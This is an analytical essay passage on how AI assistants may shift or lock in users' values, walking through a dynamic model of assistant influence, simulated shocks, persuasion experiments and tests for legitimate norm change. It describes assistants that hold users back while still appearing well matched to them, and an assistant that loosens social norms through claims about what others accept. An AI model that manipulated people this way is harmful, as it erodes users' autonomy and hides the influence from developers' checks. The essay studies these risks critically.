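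Reflective preferences are what someone would want if she knew more and thought harder. They work well when a preference rests on a mistake. If Alice wants the burger because she believes it has 200 calories, the assistant can tell her it has 900 and let her decide again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because some changes involve no error. People drift, take up new ways of life on purpose, or adapt to an addiction or an oppressive environment, and the resulting preferences need not be better or worse informed than the old ones. Carroll and colleagues add that nobody can put a person into an ideal state of knowledge and calm. An assistant would have to guess what she would want in that state, and she couldn't check the guess.

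Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest aligning an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what Alice wants, help her make an informed choice without making it for her, and leave room for her values to change through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, but not through manipulation. It might remind Alice once of what she asked for and then order the burger. The proposal replaces the question of which self to obey with the question of how an assistant should behave, which people can discuss in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will still have to decide collectively what counts as manipulation.

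### An assistant that holds its user back

In the examples of Bob and Alice, a system pushes people toward new norms, but an assistant can also reinforce the norms people already have. If many assistants do this, the result is value lock-in, in which people or whole societies stay with old values because the systems around them reinforce those values.

The earlier calculation of how far a slow learner trails its user, v/λ, treated the user's values as given. In the full model of Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant also influences them. The model has three quantities: the user's values V, the assistant's running average of those values M, and an environment E, which stands for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. At each step,

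- V changes by α(M − V) + w(E − V), and
- M changes by λ(V − M).

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence on the user, w is how quickly the user adapts to the environment, and λ is how quickly the assistant learns about the user. (The simulations add random changes and a pull towards the values of people in the user's social network.)

If the environment moves at a constant speed v, the gaps between the three eventually settle, and they can be worked out as follows.

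1. Once the gaps are constant, V and M must also move at speed v.
2. For the assistant, this means that v = λ(V − M), so it trails the user by v/λ.
3. For the user, it means that v = w(E − V) − α(V − M). Replacing V − M with v/λ and solving gives E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ), which is how far the user trails the environment.
4. The assistant trails the environment by the sum of the two gaps.

The table uses the paper's default values of v = 0.002 and w = 0.05. Its second row also uses the default values of α and λ.

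| Influence α | Learning rate λ | User behind environment | Assistant behind user | Assistant behind environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

At the default settings, influence doubles the user's lag. But the gap between assistant and user is 0.02 in each of the first three rows, so a developer who checks only how well the assistant matches its user would see no difference. The user might not notice either. In the model, she uses the assistant with probability e^(−5d²), where d is the gap, and this probability is 99.8% in all three rows. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

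A higher λ shortens the user's lag but makes the assistant react more to noise, as a larger step size does in gradient descent. The lag grows if the assistant is also the user's source of information. At the default settings, it rises from 0.08 to 0.18 when half of what she perceives of the environment is really the assistant's picture of her own values.

### Sudden shocks

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants after suddenly moving the environment by 0.8. They counted the steps until the average benefit from fitting the environment returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the influence was stronger, and the time rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

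In another simulation, the researchers moved the environment by 1.5 at step 30 and stopped at step 150. With α = 0.1, users recovered quickly from a severe initial mismatch. They describe the population with α = 0.5 as trapped in persistent poor fit, while use of the assistants stayed high.

"Trapped" is too strong, because the paper proves that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away in the basic model, though recovery can be slow. If its equations are run without noise or drift, at the default values of λ and w, users close 90% of the gap after about 46 steps without influence, 98 steps with α = 0.1, and 287 steps with α = 0.5. The simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, when about 37% of the gap would remain at α = 0.5, compared with 6% at α = 0.1.

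The same equations explain why users keep relying on the assistant. After the shock, the gap between user and assistant peaks at about 0.26 with α = 0.1, and the probability of use falls to about 71%. With α = 0.5, the gap peaks at 0.11, and the probability of use stays above 93%. The stronger influence keeps the user close to the assistant, so the assistant appears to understand her better when it is holding her back the most.

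Influence can also slow the environment, because people make up much of one another's environment. In an extension of the model, the environment E also moves a fraction κ of the way towards the population's average values at each step. Outside pressures alone would move E at 0.002 per step. With κ = 0.05, it moves at 0.001 per step without influence and 0.00067 with α = 0.1. A survey of current norms would not reveal the slowdown, since there would be no faster-moving society to compare with.

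### How far to trust the model

Tomašev and colleagues prove that the total error always increases with α, which measures how strongly the assistant, through conversation, pulls the user towards its picture of her. They call α "alignment strength" but acknowledge that the term is not standard. The result does not imply that better-aligned assistants do more harm, because in the model the assistant carries out delegated tasks equally faithfully whatever α is. An assistant that followed every instruction and influenced nobody would have an α of zero.

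The theorem also follows almost directly from the set-up. In the model, α only pulls users towards an out-of-date version of themselves, so it cannot help them when the right values keep changing. A real assistant could bring V closer to E by correcting a user's false belief or telling her about a change she had missed, but the model's equations do not include this kind of influence.

In the model, the environment always defines the right values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift. If the environment moved towards weaker protection of human rights, the lag that counts as an error in the table would be a safeguard. Their proposed remedy, which reduces α and raises λ when the user falls far behind E, has the same problem, because an assistant that could measure this distance would already know which values were right. They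 say that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals.

The simulations keep the same people throughout, so they leave out cohort replacement. Newcomers who had never used an assistant would bring current values and shorten the average lag. Nobody has measured α or w for real people, so the tables illustrate how the quantities depend on one another and are not forecasts.

### Experiments on influence

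Experiments cited by Tomašev and colleagues show that conversations with AI can change people's opinions. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, brief dialogues with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 had basic demographic information about the people it was arguing with and was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

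The results support the premise that α is above zero, but not the model's account of the direction of influence. The AI in Costello's study moved people away from views they had held firmly, whereas the assistant in the model pulls them back towards their past views. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the closest of the three to everyday use, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model also moved away from their earlier views on policy issues.

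The model seems to fit such results better when it is extended so that the developer's own fixed values also pull on M. Suppose two communities need values of +1 and −1, the developer's values are 0, and the assistant moves towards the developer's values as fast as it learns about its user. With the other settings at their defaults and no social contact between the communities, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Half of the difference between them permanently disappears, even though their environments never change. This is more worrying than a lag if the developer's values are the same for everyone.

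Costello's study also shows that influence can be something many people would welcome, which is nearly the reverse of Bob's case. But none of the three experiments measured social norms or followed a population over years of ordinary use. A change in someone's belief about a conspiracy is also weak evidence that her sense of acceptable language would shift in the same way.

### Which changes a system should follow

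A developer who wants to follow only legitimate changes could begin by asking whether the change would have happened without the system. Suppose the level of coarseness that users accept rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over five years, while among non-users it rises from 0.3 to 0.35. At least 0.05 of the users' increase probably has causes other than the assistant. The remaining 0.15 may come from using the assistant, or from the kind of people who choose to use it. Varying the assistant's language at random among users who have agreed to take part would help separate these two explanations. Non-users are an imperfect baseline because they talk to users and read what assistants have written. As assistants spread, non-users will also become fewer and less typical.

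Knowing what caused a change does not settle whether it is legitimate. The people in Costello's study would presumably have kept their beliefs if the AI had not argued with them, so a system that followed only changes made without AI involvement would have to keep treating them as believers. A norm can also shift for bad reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rumour or a campaign of intimidation. A changed answer may also come only from fatigue, as it might have in the kidney-allocation study.

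How the change came about is a better guide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning, reflection and deliberate effort from adaptation to bad circumstances. People should still endorse a change of the first kind when they are told everything about it. If users learn that an assistant has been making its language coarser by 0.01 a month and still prefer the new level, the developer has some reason to keep it. If they object, their earlier lack of complaints was not consent. Users' approval is limited evidence, though, because the converted Bob would also approve of how he was converted. The developer should therefore put the same question to people whom the assistant has not yet influenced.

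Social norms need a further safeguard because they depend on what people believe about one another. An assistant that says "most people are fine with this now" can loosen a norm without changing anyone's private opinion, and if enough people act on the statement, it becomes true. Beliefs about other people's views can change quickly, as they did after the *Obergefell* ruling. When an assistant describes what others accept, it should rely on surveys that include people who don't use it, and say when those surveys were done.
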